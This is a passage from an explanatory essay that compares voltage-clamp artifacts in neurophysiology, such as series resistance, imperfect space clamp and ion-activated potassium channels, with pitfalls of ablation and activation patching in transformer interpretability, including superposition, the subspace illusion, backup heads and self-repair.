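The correction is only as accurate as the amplifier's estimates of the cell's electrical properties. Lei, Clerx and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for variability in ion current recordings using a mathematical model*, tested an amplifier on a circuit built from known parts. The amplifier estimated the membrane resistance at 91 megohms when the true value was 500, and the voltage offset at −1.2 millivolts when there was none. The circuit had slow dynamics, as a real cell does, but the amplifier's estimation routine assumed a simple resistor and capacitor.

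### Modelling the faults of the clamp

Because some error always remains, physiologists now model the apparatus along with the cell. In the same paper, Lei and colleagues reanalysed recordings that an automated machine had made simultaneously from 124 hamster cells, all engineered with the same potassium channel gene. The channels still seemed to open and close at different rates in different cells.

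The team compared two explanations. In the first, the clamp was perfect and each cell had its own channel kinetics, which required 1,116 parameters. In the second, all cells shared the same kinetics but differed in the number of channels and in the clamp's errors, which required 380. The first fitted the original records better, as a model with more parameters should, but the second predicted the responses to other voltage protocols at least as well, and often better. Most of the apparent difference between the cells' channels therefore probably came from the clamp's errors.

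Sodium currents are harder to measure because they are large and fast. *Resolving Artifacts in Voltage-Clamp Experiments with Computational Modeling* (Lei, Clark and colleagues, 2025) simulated typical experiments with 80 per cent compensation and averaged the resulting current-voltage curves. The peak current was 10 to 30 per cent too small and occurred at a voltage 10 to 25 millivolts too negative. Averaging 75 cells instead of 5 did not help, because the errors were all in the same direction.

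They also simulated a drug that reduces the sodium conductance and does nothing else. A smaller current loses less voltage across the series resistance, so the drug also made the clamp more accurate. As a result, the drug appeared to shift the channels' voltage dependence by about 10 millivolts. This happened even when the simulated experimenters rejected every cell with a series resistance above 4 megohms.

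Near the threshold for opening sodium channels, series resistance can restore the feedback loop that the clamp is supposed to cut, because a small inward current makes the membrane slightly more positive than the command. This causes a large, delayed spike of current at a command voltage that should have produced a small one. Correcting such records by simulation requires an accurate model of the channel. The team tried two published sodium models, and only one reproduced the delays.

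### Dendrites beyond the clamp's reach

Even without series resistance, a pipette controls the voltage well only near its tip. Physiologists call uniform control over the whole membrane a space clamp. Hodgkin and Huxley achieved it with a wire along the axon, and a small round cell comes close to it without one. A pipette often fails to control the voltage in a neuron's dendrites, the thin branches where the neuron receives most of its synapses.

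An experimenter can check how well a clamp holds the voltage by recording with a second electrode. In *Somatic Integration of Single Ion Channel Responses of α7 Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptors*, a study of neurons from the hypothalamus, two electrodes sat about 22 micrometres apart on the cell body. When one clamped the voltage, the other still recorded voltage steps averaging 0.22 millivolts, compared with 2.87 millivolts without the clamp. The clamp therefore controlled the voltage well within the cell body, but the measurement doesn't cover the dendrites.

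Poleg-Polsky and Diamond (2011), in *Imperfect Space Clamp Permits Electrotonic Interactions between Inhibitory and Excitatory Synaptic Conductances*, simulated what happens farther from the electrode. They scattered 300 excitatory and 300 inhibitory synapses over a model neuron and clamped the cell body at −60 millivolts, the voltage at which no current flows through the inhibitory synapses. In theory, the electrode should then record only the excitatory current. It recorded 0.18 nanoamperes of inward current when only the excitatory synapses were active, but 0.13 when the inhibitory synapses were active too.

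The loss occurs because excitation pushes the dendrite away from −60 millivolts. If a stretch of dendrite reaches −40 millivolts, the inhibitory synapses there have a driving voltage of 20 millivolts and pass an outward current that cancels some of the inward current. An experimenter who trusted the clamp would probably conclude that the inhibitory cells had reduced transmitter release from the excitatory ones, although the model contained no such mechanism. On thin, distant dendrites, these interactions could hide up to 80 per cent of the signal.

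Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Determination of effective synaptic conductances using somatic voltage clamp*, explain why the usual calculation can even give impossible results. Experimenters hold the cell body at several voltages and fit a straight line to the synaptic current. In a cell with perfect space clamp, the slope $k$ and intercept $b$ of the line would give the excitatory and inhibitory conductances:

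$$k = g_E + g_I, \qquad b = g_E\,\varepsilon_E + g_I\,\varepsilon_I$$

Here $\varepsilon_E$ and $\varepsilon_I$ are the reversal voltages relative to rest. Now suppose both synapses are at the same place on a dendrite, and only a fraction $\alpha$ of a signal survives the trip between there and the cell body. The clamp's voltage shrinks on the way out, and the current it causes shrinks again on the way back, so for small conductances the slope is multiplied by $\alpha^2$. The intercept is multiplied by $\alpha$ only once. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\varepsilon_E = 70$ and $\varepsilon_I = -10$ millivolts, the calculation gives:

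| True $g_E$, $g_I$ (nanosiemens) | Measured slope | Measured intercept (picoamperes) | Calculated $g_E$, $g_I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.44, 0.06 |
| 2, 1 | 0.75 | 65 | 0.91, −0.16 |

The experimenter can at least tell from the negative conductance in the second row that something is wrong. The first row is more dangerous because both numbers look plausible, but excitation appears seven times as strong as inhibition when the two are equal.

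Records sometimes show other signs of poor control, such as the "notches" of inward current that Halliwell and colleagues mention. These appear well after the start of a voltage step, when a poorly controlled region fires by itself.

### Channels that respond to ions as well as voltage

Suppose now that the voltage is right everywhere. The clamp still separates the currents only if the channels affect one another through the voltage alone. For a potassium current, a fuller equation is

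$$I_K = g_K\big(V,\,[Ca]_i,\,[Na]_i\big)\,\big(V - E_K([K]_o)\big)$$

Even if the amplifier holds $V$ perfectly constant, blocking one current may change another. Calcium or sodium entering the cell can change the conductance, and potassium collecting outside can change the equilibrium voltage.

Meech and Standen (1975), in *Potassium activation in Helix aspersa neurones under voltage clamp*, showed that calcium entry activates part of the potassium current in snail neurons. Cobalt, which blocks calcium channels, reversibly reduced the potassium current by 25 to 50 per cent. In normal saline, the current rose with depolarisation, then fell at very positive voltages, giving the current-voltage curve an "n" shape. Calcium entry would produce this shape because less calcium enters at very positive voltages, where its driving voltage is small. In calcium-free saline, the current was smaller and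 the "n" disappeared.

They concluded that the cells had two types of potassium channel, one opened by voltage and the other by calcium. The potassium blocker TEA would not have revealed this, because it blocked both types at about the same concentration.

The sodium route went unnoticed for longer because the experimenters' own method of isolating currents hid it. Physiologists studying potassium currents in mammalian neurons usually add tetrodotoxin to remove the sodium current. Budelli and colleagues found in *Na+-activated K+ channels express a large delayed outward current in neurons* (2009) that in some rat neurons this also removes one of the largest potassium currents, because sodium entering the cell opens the channels that carry it. *GABA-B Controls Persistent Na+ Current and Coupled Na+-Activated K+ Current* notes that channels of this family lack the string of charged amino acids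 that many other channels use to sense voltage. Clamping the voltage therefore does little to control whether they open.

In *Sodium-Activated Potassium Channels Are Functionally Coupled to Persistent Sodium Currents*, Hage and Salkoff (2012) traced this coupling in small patches of membrane pulled from rat neurons. The solution on the inner side contained no sodium, so any sodium there had to come through the membrane.

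| Change to the outside solution | Late outward current, as a share of the original | After restoring sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Choline in place of sodium | 63.5% | 88.4% |
| Lithium in place of sodium | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Tetrodotoxin added | 47.3% | not reported |

The lithium experiment is the most useful of the three. Lithium passes through sodium channels, so an inward current could still flow, but the potassium current fell anyway. The potassium channels must therefore respond to sodium itself and not to the current it carries. To rule out a direct effect of tetrodotoxin, Hage and Salkoff applied it to kidney cells engineered to carry the potassium channel, with sodium supplied from inside. The potassium current was 101 per cent of its original value.

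In whole cells, they also held the voltage at −50 millivolts before each step, which removed most of the brief, large sodium current. The sodium-dependent potassium current hardly changed, because its sodium came from a much smaller current that persists for as long as the voltage is held. Measuring the sodium concentration in the pipette would not have exposed the link either, because by their estimate it would have risen by only about a quarter of a micromole per litre in an hour. The sodium must therefore act close to where it enters. Each group had only four or five patches, but the three treatments gave consistent results.

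These neurons violate the 1952 assumption that removing sodium leaves the potassium current unchanged. In the earlier worked example, with $k$ at 0.2, if the potassium current fell to 63.5 per cent of its original value, the formulas would give 0.27 for that current instead of 0.5. The test with two drugs would reveal the problem, because the sodium-activated potassium current would be missing from both records and their sum would fall short of the original total.

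Potassium outside the cell provides the third route. Brown gives potassium concentrations of 10 millimolar outside a squid axon and 345 inside, and $E_K$ changes by 58 millivolts for each tenfold change in their ratio. That puts $E_K$ at −89 millivolts. If potassium leaving the axon doubled the concentration in the thin layer of fluid just outside, $E_K$ would move to −72. At a command of 0 millivolts, the potassium current would then fall by about a fifth with no change in voltage or conductance. Every other potassium current across that stretch of membrane would shrink in proportion, so blocking the largest one would reduce the buildup and make the others grow.

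An experimenter can detect this by depolarising the membrane for different lengths of time, stepping back to a series of voltages, and finding where the potassium current reverses. A less negative reversal voltage after longer pulses indicates that potassium has built up.

### What the next component reads

When a researcher overwrites an activation, an effect similar to series resistance can make the value a later component receives differ from the value the researcher set. In most transformers, each component divides the residual stream by a normalisation factor before reading it. In the earlier example, the stream holds two numbers, 3 and 4, which a component reads as 0.85 and 1.13. If a researcher doubles the first number to 6, the factor rises from 3.54 to 5.10, and the component reads 1.18 and 0.78. Its reading of the first number rises by 39 per cent instead of 100, and its reading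 of the second falls even though the researcher did not change that number.

The shortfall grows with the size of the command, as it does with series resistance. Recording the values both before and after the normalisation tests for it.

### Information stored in more than one place

A more serious problem is that other activations may carry the same information as the clamped one. Suppose two attention heads each write +1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre, and a later component uses only the sign of their sum. Clamping either head alone to 0 leaves the sum at +1 or −1, so its sign doesn't change. Clamping both makes the sum 0 for both landmarks, which removes the distinction. When only one head is clamped, the other writes the same value as before, whereas in self-repair other components react to the clamp.

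Copies can also exist at other token positions. If a researcher patches the stream at the word "Colosseum" after layer 10, heads in layers 1 to 10 may already have copied the landmark's identity to later words. The patch only affects what heads read from layer 11 onwards.

During text generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. If a researcher switches on a clamp after the model has processed the prompt, the cache stays unchanged, and the model can still use the information the clamp was meant to remove when it processes each new token. The researcher can check whether the cache mattered by running the prompt again with the clamp on from the start and comparing the two outputs.

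For the other copies, a general test is to try to read the information back out:

1. Run the model with the clamp on for many prompts, and save the activations at later layers and at all positions.
2. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these activations which landmark each prompt named.
3. Test the probe on prompts it has not seen. Accuracy well above chance means that the information survived somewhere.
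4. Clamp the places where the probe succeeded, and see whether the behaviour now changes.

The probe must be trained on the clamped runs, because a probe trained on ordinary runs may have learned to read only the copy that the researcher removed. It would then fail after the clamp even if a second copy were intact.

The last step is necessary because the network may not use everything that a probe can decode. A probe can also miss information that the network could use. For example, if a fact depends on whether two numbers have the same sign, and each sign alone is uninformative, a linear probe will do no better than chance, but a later MLP could easily compute the answer.

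### Several features in one activation

The opposite problem arises when a clamp removes more than the researcher intended. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose an activation is $h = a f_1 + b f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of $c$. A researcher who wants to remove the first feature takes out everything along $f_1$:

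$$h' = h - (h\cdot f_1)\,f_1 = b\,(f_2 - c f_1)$$

With $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $c = 0.5$, the activation measures 4 along $f_1$, although the first feature's strength is 2. Along $f_2$ it measures 5 before the clamp and 3 after it. A later component that reads along $f_2$ therefore receives 40 per cent less, partly because the clamp removes some of the second feature's contribution. A drug used to block sodium channels would cause a similar problem if it also blocked some of the potassium channels.

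Hage and Salkoff tested their drug where there was no sodium current to block. A network researcher can likewise apply the clamp to inputs that lack the target feature. If the output changes on such inputs, the clamp is removing something besides its target. For example, with $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, the clamp still lowers the reading along $f_2$ from 4 to 3.

Learned features are meant to untangle these overlaps, but they reconstruct an activation only approximately:

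$$h = \sum_i a_i d_i + e$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $e$ is the part that the features miss. Suppose a layer writes the landmark with a strength of 10, of which the "Colosseum" feature captures 8 and $e$ contains the remaining 2. Setting the feature to 0 leaves a fifth of the signal. If later components only need a strength of 1, the model will still answer "Rome", and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the landmark's identity doesn't matter.

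Discarding $e$ closes this route but alters the model even before the researcher clamps a feature. Two runs help separate these effects. In one, the researcher uses the full reconstruction without $e$ and changes no feature, which shows how much damage the reconstruction does by itself. In the other, the researcher keeps $e$, sets the feature to 0, and trains a probe on $e$ alone. If the probe can identify the landmark, $e$ also carries information about it.

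### The subspace illusion

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers often replace an activation's value along only one direction or a few, which together form a subspace, rather than replacing the whole activation. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the behaviour through a normally dormant direction, along which the activation does not vary between inputs.

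Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, $(p, q)$. $p$ is +1 on the Colosseum prompt and −1 on the Louvre prompt, but no later layer uses it. $q$ is 0 on both prompts, but if it changed, later layers would add $4q$ to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". The information about the landmark that affects the output passes through other components, which give a logit difference of −2 on the Louvre prompt.

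Now the researcher patches the Louvre run along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $(2, 0)$, which has a component of $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$.

| Patched from the Colosseum run | Activation in the Louvre run | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| $p$ only | (1, 0) | −2 |
| $q$ only | (−1, 0) | −2 |
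| The whole activation | (1, 0) | −2 |
| The value along $v$ | (0, 1) | +2 |

The component has no influence on the answer in either ordinary run. The diagonal patch still makes the model answer "Rome", because it uses the difference in $p$ to switch on $q$. The value along $v$ also distinguishes the two prompts perfectly, so a probe and a patch would both seem to confirm, wrongly, that the model gets the landmark's identity from this component.

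Distributed alignment search can find such directions because it trains the subspace to produce the intended change in output. Grant and colleagues point out that any change along a dormant direction, by definition, takes the activation outside its natural distribution. The illusion can also arise in many ways inside an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on what the MLP writes, and the activations along any of them may happen to differ between two prompts.

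Based on the table, a first test is to patch the whole component. If patching a single direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation has none, the direction may be an illusion. The effect could also be real but cancelled by an opposite effect along another direction when the whole activation is patched.

A stricter test splits the direction into the part that the next weights map to zero and the part that affects their output, then patches only the second part. A genuine route should keep most of its effect under this patch. In the example, the second part is $q$, and patching it does nothing. The split is exact for an MLP's hidden activations, since only one matrix multiplies them. It is harder for the residual stream, which many later components use in different ways.

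Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024, arguing that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice resulted from how the subspaces had been trained and evaluated. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dormant. A direction that never varies on prompts about landmarks may vary on prompts about rivers. A patch along it would then use a real mechanism in the model, though not the one that produced the answer under study. Recording the direction's values on a broad set of texts would show whether it varies outside the test prompts.

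More flexible methods make the problem worse. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argued that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can align a network with any proposed algorithm. A sensible control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search also succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

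## When other components compensate for the clamped one

Compensation is easiest to see in an unclamped membrane. By the membrane equation, the ionic currents add up to zero when the voltage is steady and no electrode injects current. If a drug then blocks an outward current of 1 nanoampere, the voltage changes until the remaining currents have together shifted by exactly 1 nanoampere and the sum is zero again. Because the total is the same before and after, an experimenter who measured only the total would find no difference.

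Under a voltage clamp, the amplifier supplies this difference instead, so the recorded current changes by the full nanoampere, unless some of the remaining channels also respond to something besides voltage, such as calcium.

Clamping a single component of a network gives no such protection, because it fixes that component's output but leaves the inputs to later components free to change. In the toy network, B made up for the whole loss of A, but this need not happen in general, because logits, unlike charge in a membrane, are not conserved. Later components may offset all, some or none of a loss, or make it worse. Researchers call it self-repair when later components offset a loss within the same run.

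### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task they call indirect object identification. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They found 26 attention heads that carry out most of the task and sorted them into seven groups.

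| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John" |
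| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

To check for missed name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found, all at once, by replacing each head's output with its average over matched sentences containing three unrelated names. These heads have large direct effects, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Path patching then showed that other heads in the damaged model were writing the right name. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly copy "John".

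*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a different set-up. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing one head at a time would therefore have badly underestimated their combined effect.

"Backup" is a misleading name for some of the eight backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference falls when they ablate a head, first with the name movers intact and then without them. For head 10.2, the fall grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 switched from lowering the logit difference (−0.36) to raising it (+0.24), and so did 10.7, one of the negative name movers (−1.25 to +0.27). But ablating heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backup heads that resemble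 name movers, had about the same effect in either case.

Head 9.0 could not have changed in response to the knockout, because it receives no input from the name movers. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer as 9.0, and 10.0 is in the next one. Wang and colleagues counted 9.0 as a backup because they chose backups by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown.

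To find backups for the name movers, Gong and colleagues ablate each of the other heads twice, once with the name movers present and once without, and rank these heads by how much more damage the second ablation does. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with at most 67 per cent for the standard scores they computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, which is below chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. Their measure covers the model's whole output, not just the two names, which may be why it ranks the backups so well even though Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that several of the backups barely change.

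### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

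"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, it replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer at the last token with that layer's output on another prompt. It did this with 15 other prompts in turn because a single replacement gave noisy results. It then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of the replacement on that logit.

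In the examples shown in "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated.

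These two reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. The size of the reaction was also fairly predictable from the layer's direct effect, which accounted for 92 per cent of the variation at layer 23 of 32. Almost all of the reaction at that layer came from MLPs.

It is not obvious why a network would learn to compensate for a missing layer, since nobody removes its layers in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it.

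### Partial and noisy repair

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models while the models read ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

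Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. Even for the same head, it varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still find the main components of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out even after partial repair. Ablation is less reliable for identifying components of borderline importance.

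Some of this repair requires no reaction from any head or MLP, because removing a head usually lowers the final normalisation factor and so enlarges what remains. If $S$ is the normalisation factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent change in scale makes up for more than a third of the 0.5 lost with the head.

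Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of around 30 per cent for the effect of normalisation, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream shrank on 91 per cent of the tokens tested when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero.

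Another part of the repair comes from components that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of the self-repair. When they ablated a particular head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules or have a single explanation.

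### Opposition in the intact network

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to a range of levels, or doses, written $\lambda$, instead of just removing them. A dose of +1 is the neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between.

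At each dose they measured how much various later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. If these were emergency backups, their contribution should stay flat and then rise once the signal had fallen far enough. Instead, 68 of the 81 directions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at +½ and −½ fairly well. The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of the 68, and they call these 52 counterweights. A counterweight with own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −3, for example, contributes −2 in the ordinary run, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. It already opposes the signal in the ordinary run, so removing the signal reduces that opposition rather than switching the counterweight on. Component B in the toy network is also a counterweight over part of its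 range.

This also explains how a component can look idle when it isn't. With own = 3 and $\gamma$ = −3, the component contributes 0 in the ordinary run, so ablating it there does nothing. At a dose of 0 it contributes 3. Gong and colleagues call such components dormant, and they prove that the usual measurements on an intact model cannot always distinguish them from irrelevant ones. Their method would find both a counterweight like this one and a true switch. Varying the dose can distinguish the two, and for this task the results favour counterweights.

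It is unclear how general this is. Ahmad and colleagues looked only at directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so we can't tell from the ratio of 52 to 16 how common counterweights are. The straight line also no longer holds beyond −1. But in a second task, using the Mary and John sentences, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

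Components often oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. Scaling one layer's output changed the next layer's opposition roughly in proportion.

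Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also removes part of the next layer's response to it. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there. The pattern develops during training. OLMo 7B did not show it consistently after 5 per cent of training but did after 21 per cent.

### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how repair changes with model size, again on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They set the heads that retrieve the right name to zero and divided the repair into contributions from copy-suppression heads, all other heads and MLPs, and the final normalisation. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, as the negative name movers do. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which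 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

They then compared six Pythia models that had trained on the same text in the same order. Ten heads contribute more in some models than in others, so they compared the models at the same amount of direct contribution removed, 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated fully and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a loss of about 0.38 logits. The smallest model had more suppression that could be reduced, since its copy-suppression heads normally lowered the right answer's lead by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest.

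The larger model may still have backups. In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues held the reacting heads at their ordinary outputs, which is the closest a network researcher can come to the protection a voltage clamp gives.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, all free to react | Loss, backup heads held | Loss, backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
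| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, holding both groups brought the loss close to the direct contribution removed, so those heads account for nearly all of the repair. In the largest model, the attention heads' reactions added up to only 0.07 logits, but holding a selected group of them increased the loss by 0.30. A small total therefore doesn't show that no heads reacted, since some may help while others harm. With both groups held, the loss in the two larger models was greater than the contribution removed, so the components still free to change must have made the damage worse.

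Normalisation mattered less in these newer studies than in Rushing and Nanda's. It contributed at most 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the reactions they checked to it. This may be partly because Rushing and Nanda measured a single token's logit, while the newer studies measured logit differences between answers, and the first term in Rushing and Nanda's formula grows with the quantity measured. For a logit difference of 4, the same 2 per cent change in scale would restore only 0.07 of the lost 0.5, compared with 0.19 for a logit of 10.

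Gupta and colleagues found a broadly similar decline with size when they reduced the precision of the heads' weights instead of removing the heads. But they studied one task, and their largest Pythia model is small by current standards, so the results do not show that ablation becomes reliable in the biggest models.

### Redundancy without a reaction

A network can also keep working without a component even if the other components don't react to its loss. For *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) wrote software that can clamp any activation in a network, during or after training. They took their approach from optogenetics, a technique that lets neuroscientists control the activity of chosen neurons with light.

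Their networks had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of the two characters. The network had to give that character's label. For the sequence A, 0, B, 1, A, the right answer is 0. After training, accuracy was 99.99 per cent, and all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree as induction heads, attending more to the correct label than to the wrong one.

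In the trained network, removing any one of these heads made almost no difference, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points. But when Singh and colleagues switched off every other head in the second layer, Head 3 alone reached about 98 per cent. The other seven heads together also reached about 98 per cent without Head 3. Removing Head 3 therefore hid the fact that it could do nearly the whole task by itself. Heads that attended more strongly to the correct label also did better alone.

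When Head 3 is removed, the other seven heads produce exactly the same output as before, because heads in the same layer cannot read one another's output. These networks also have no later layer that could compensate. The seven heads' output is already enough for the task, so this is not self-repair. Training had produced more capacity than the task needed, even without dropout.

Singh and colleagues retrained the network with all but one of its eight second-layer heads clamped off from the start, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, though more slowly than the full network. The other heads seem to speed up learning rather than make it possible.

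### Removing a component and keeping it alone

Singh and colleagues warn against relying on removal alone. Using both tests gives four possible results:

| | Works with only this component | Fails with only this component |
|---|---|---|
| **Works without it** | It can do the job, and so can others | It is unnecessary, or contributes a little alongside others |
| **Fails without it** | It does the job by itself | It is necessary but depends on others |

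Testing "only this component" has to mean removing only the others that might do the same job. Singh and colleagues left the first layer running because induction heads need its output. In a large model, the researcher has to decide which heads count as possible substitutes, and removing many at once may push the activations far outside their natural range. A head may also do well alone only because it reacts to the absence of the others. The test shows what a component can do, which may be more than it does in an ordinary run.

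If a behaviour survives the removal of a component, a third run separates self-repair from redundancy. The researcher removes the component again but holds the others at their original outputs. The behaviour now fails if it depended on the other components changing their outputs (self-repair), and survives if their original outputs were already enough (redundancy).

### Similar activity from different channel mixtures

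Physiologists have found a similar redundancy in simulated neural circuits. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) describes simulations of more than 20 million versions of a small circuit in the crustacean nervous system. In the real circuit, a few types of neuron fire in a fixed order, producing the pyloric rhythm. The model reduces the circuit to three cells, and its versions differ in the strengths of the synapses and the cells' membrane properties. Many very different combinations of these values produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

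A cell's currents can be combined in many different proportions. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, a later study of the same model, each cell has a sodium current, two calcium currents, three potassium currents and several others. A cell with less of one potassium current might keep its rhythm by having more of another.

The closest match in neural networks comes from Singh and colleagues' last experiment, which compared separately trained networks. A network that used only Head 3, one that used only a different head, and one that used all eight performed almost equally well. In both cases, no one can work out what each part contributes from the behaviour of the whole, and a contribution measured in one neuron or network may not hold in another that behaves the same. Interventions can expose the difference. *Mapping circuit dynamics during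 function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into seemingly identical circuits can reveal that their connections differ.

Prinz and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether searching a large database of models is an adequate way to learn how animals build their circuits. If real neurons do vary this much, a voltage clamp is well suited to showing it, because the experimenter measures each current in each cell instead of inferring it from the rhythm. Two cells with the same rhythm but different channel mixtures would give different records at the same command voltage.

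## Measuring how much a component's effect depends on the others

Under a voltage clamp, the test of independence with tetrodotoxin and TEA comes down to one equation for four recordings at the same voltage: one without drugs, one with each drug and one with both. If the sodium and potassium currents don't affect each other,

$$I - I_{TTX} - I_{TEA} + I_{both} = 0$$

In the earlier example, the inward sodium current is 1.5 and the outward potassium current is 0.5. If we ignore the leak and count inward current as positive, the four recordings are 1.0, −0.5, 1.5 and 0, so the left side is 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0. If tetrodotoxin also cuts the potassium current to 47 per cent, as it did in Hage and Salkoff's rat neurons, the second recording becomes −0.24 and the left side becomes −0.26, which is the part of the potassium current that depended on sodium entering the cell.

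Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same arithmetic on transformers, although they take it from causal mediation analysis and not from physiology.

### Four runs

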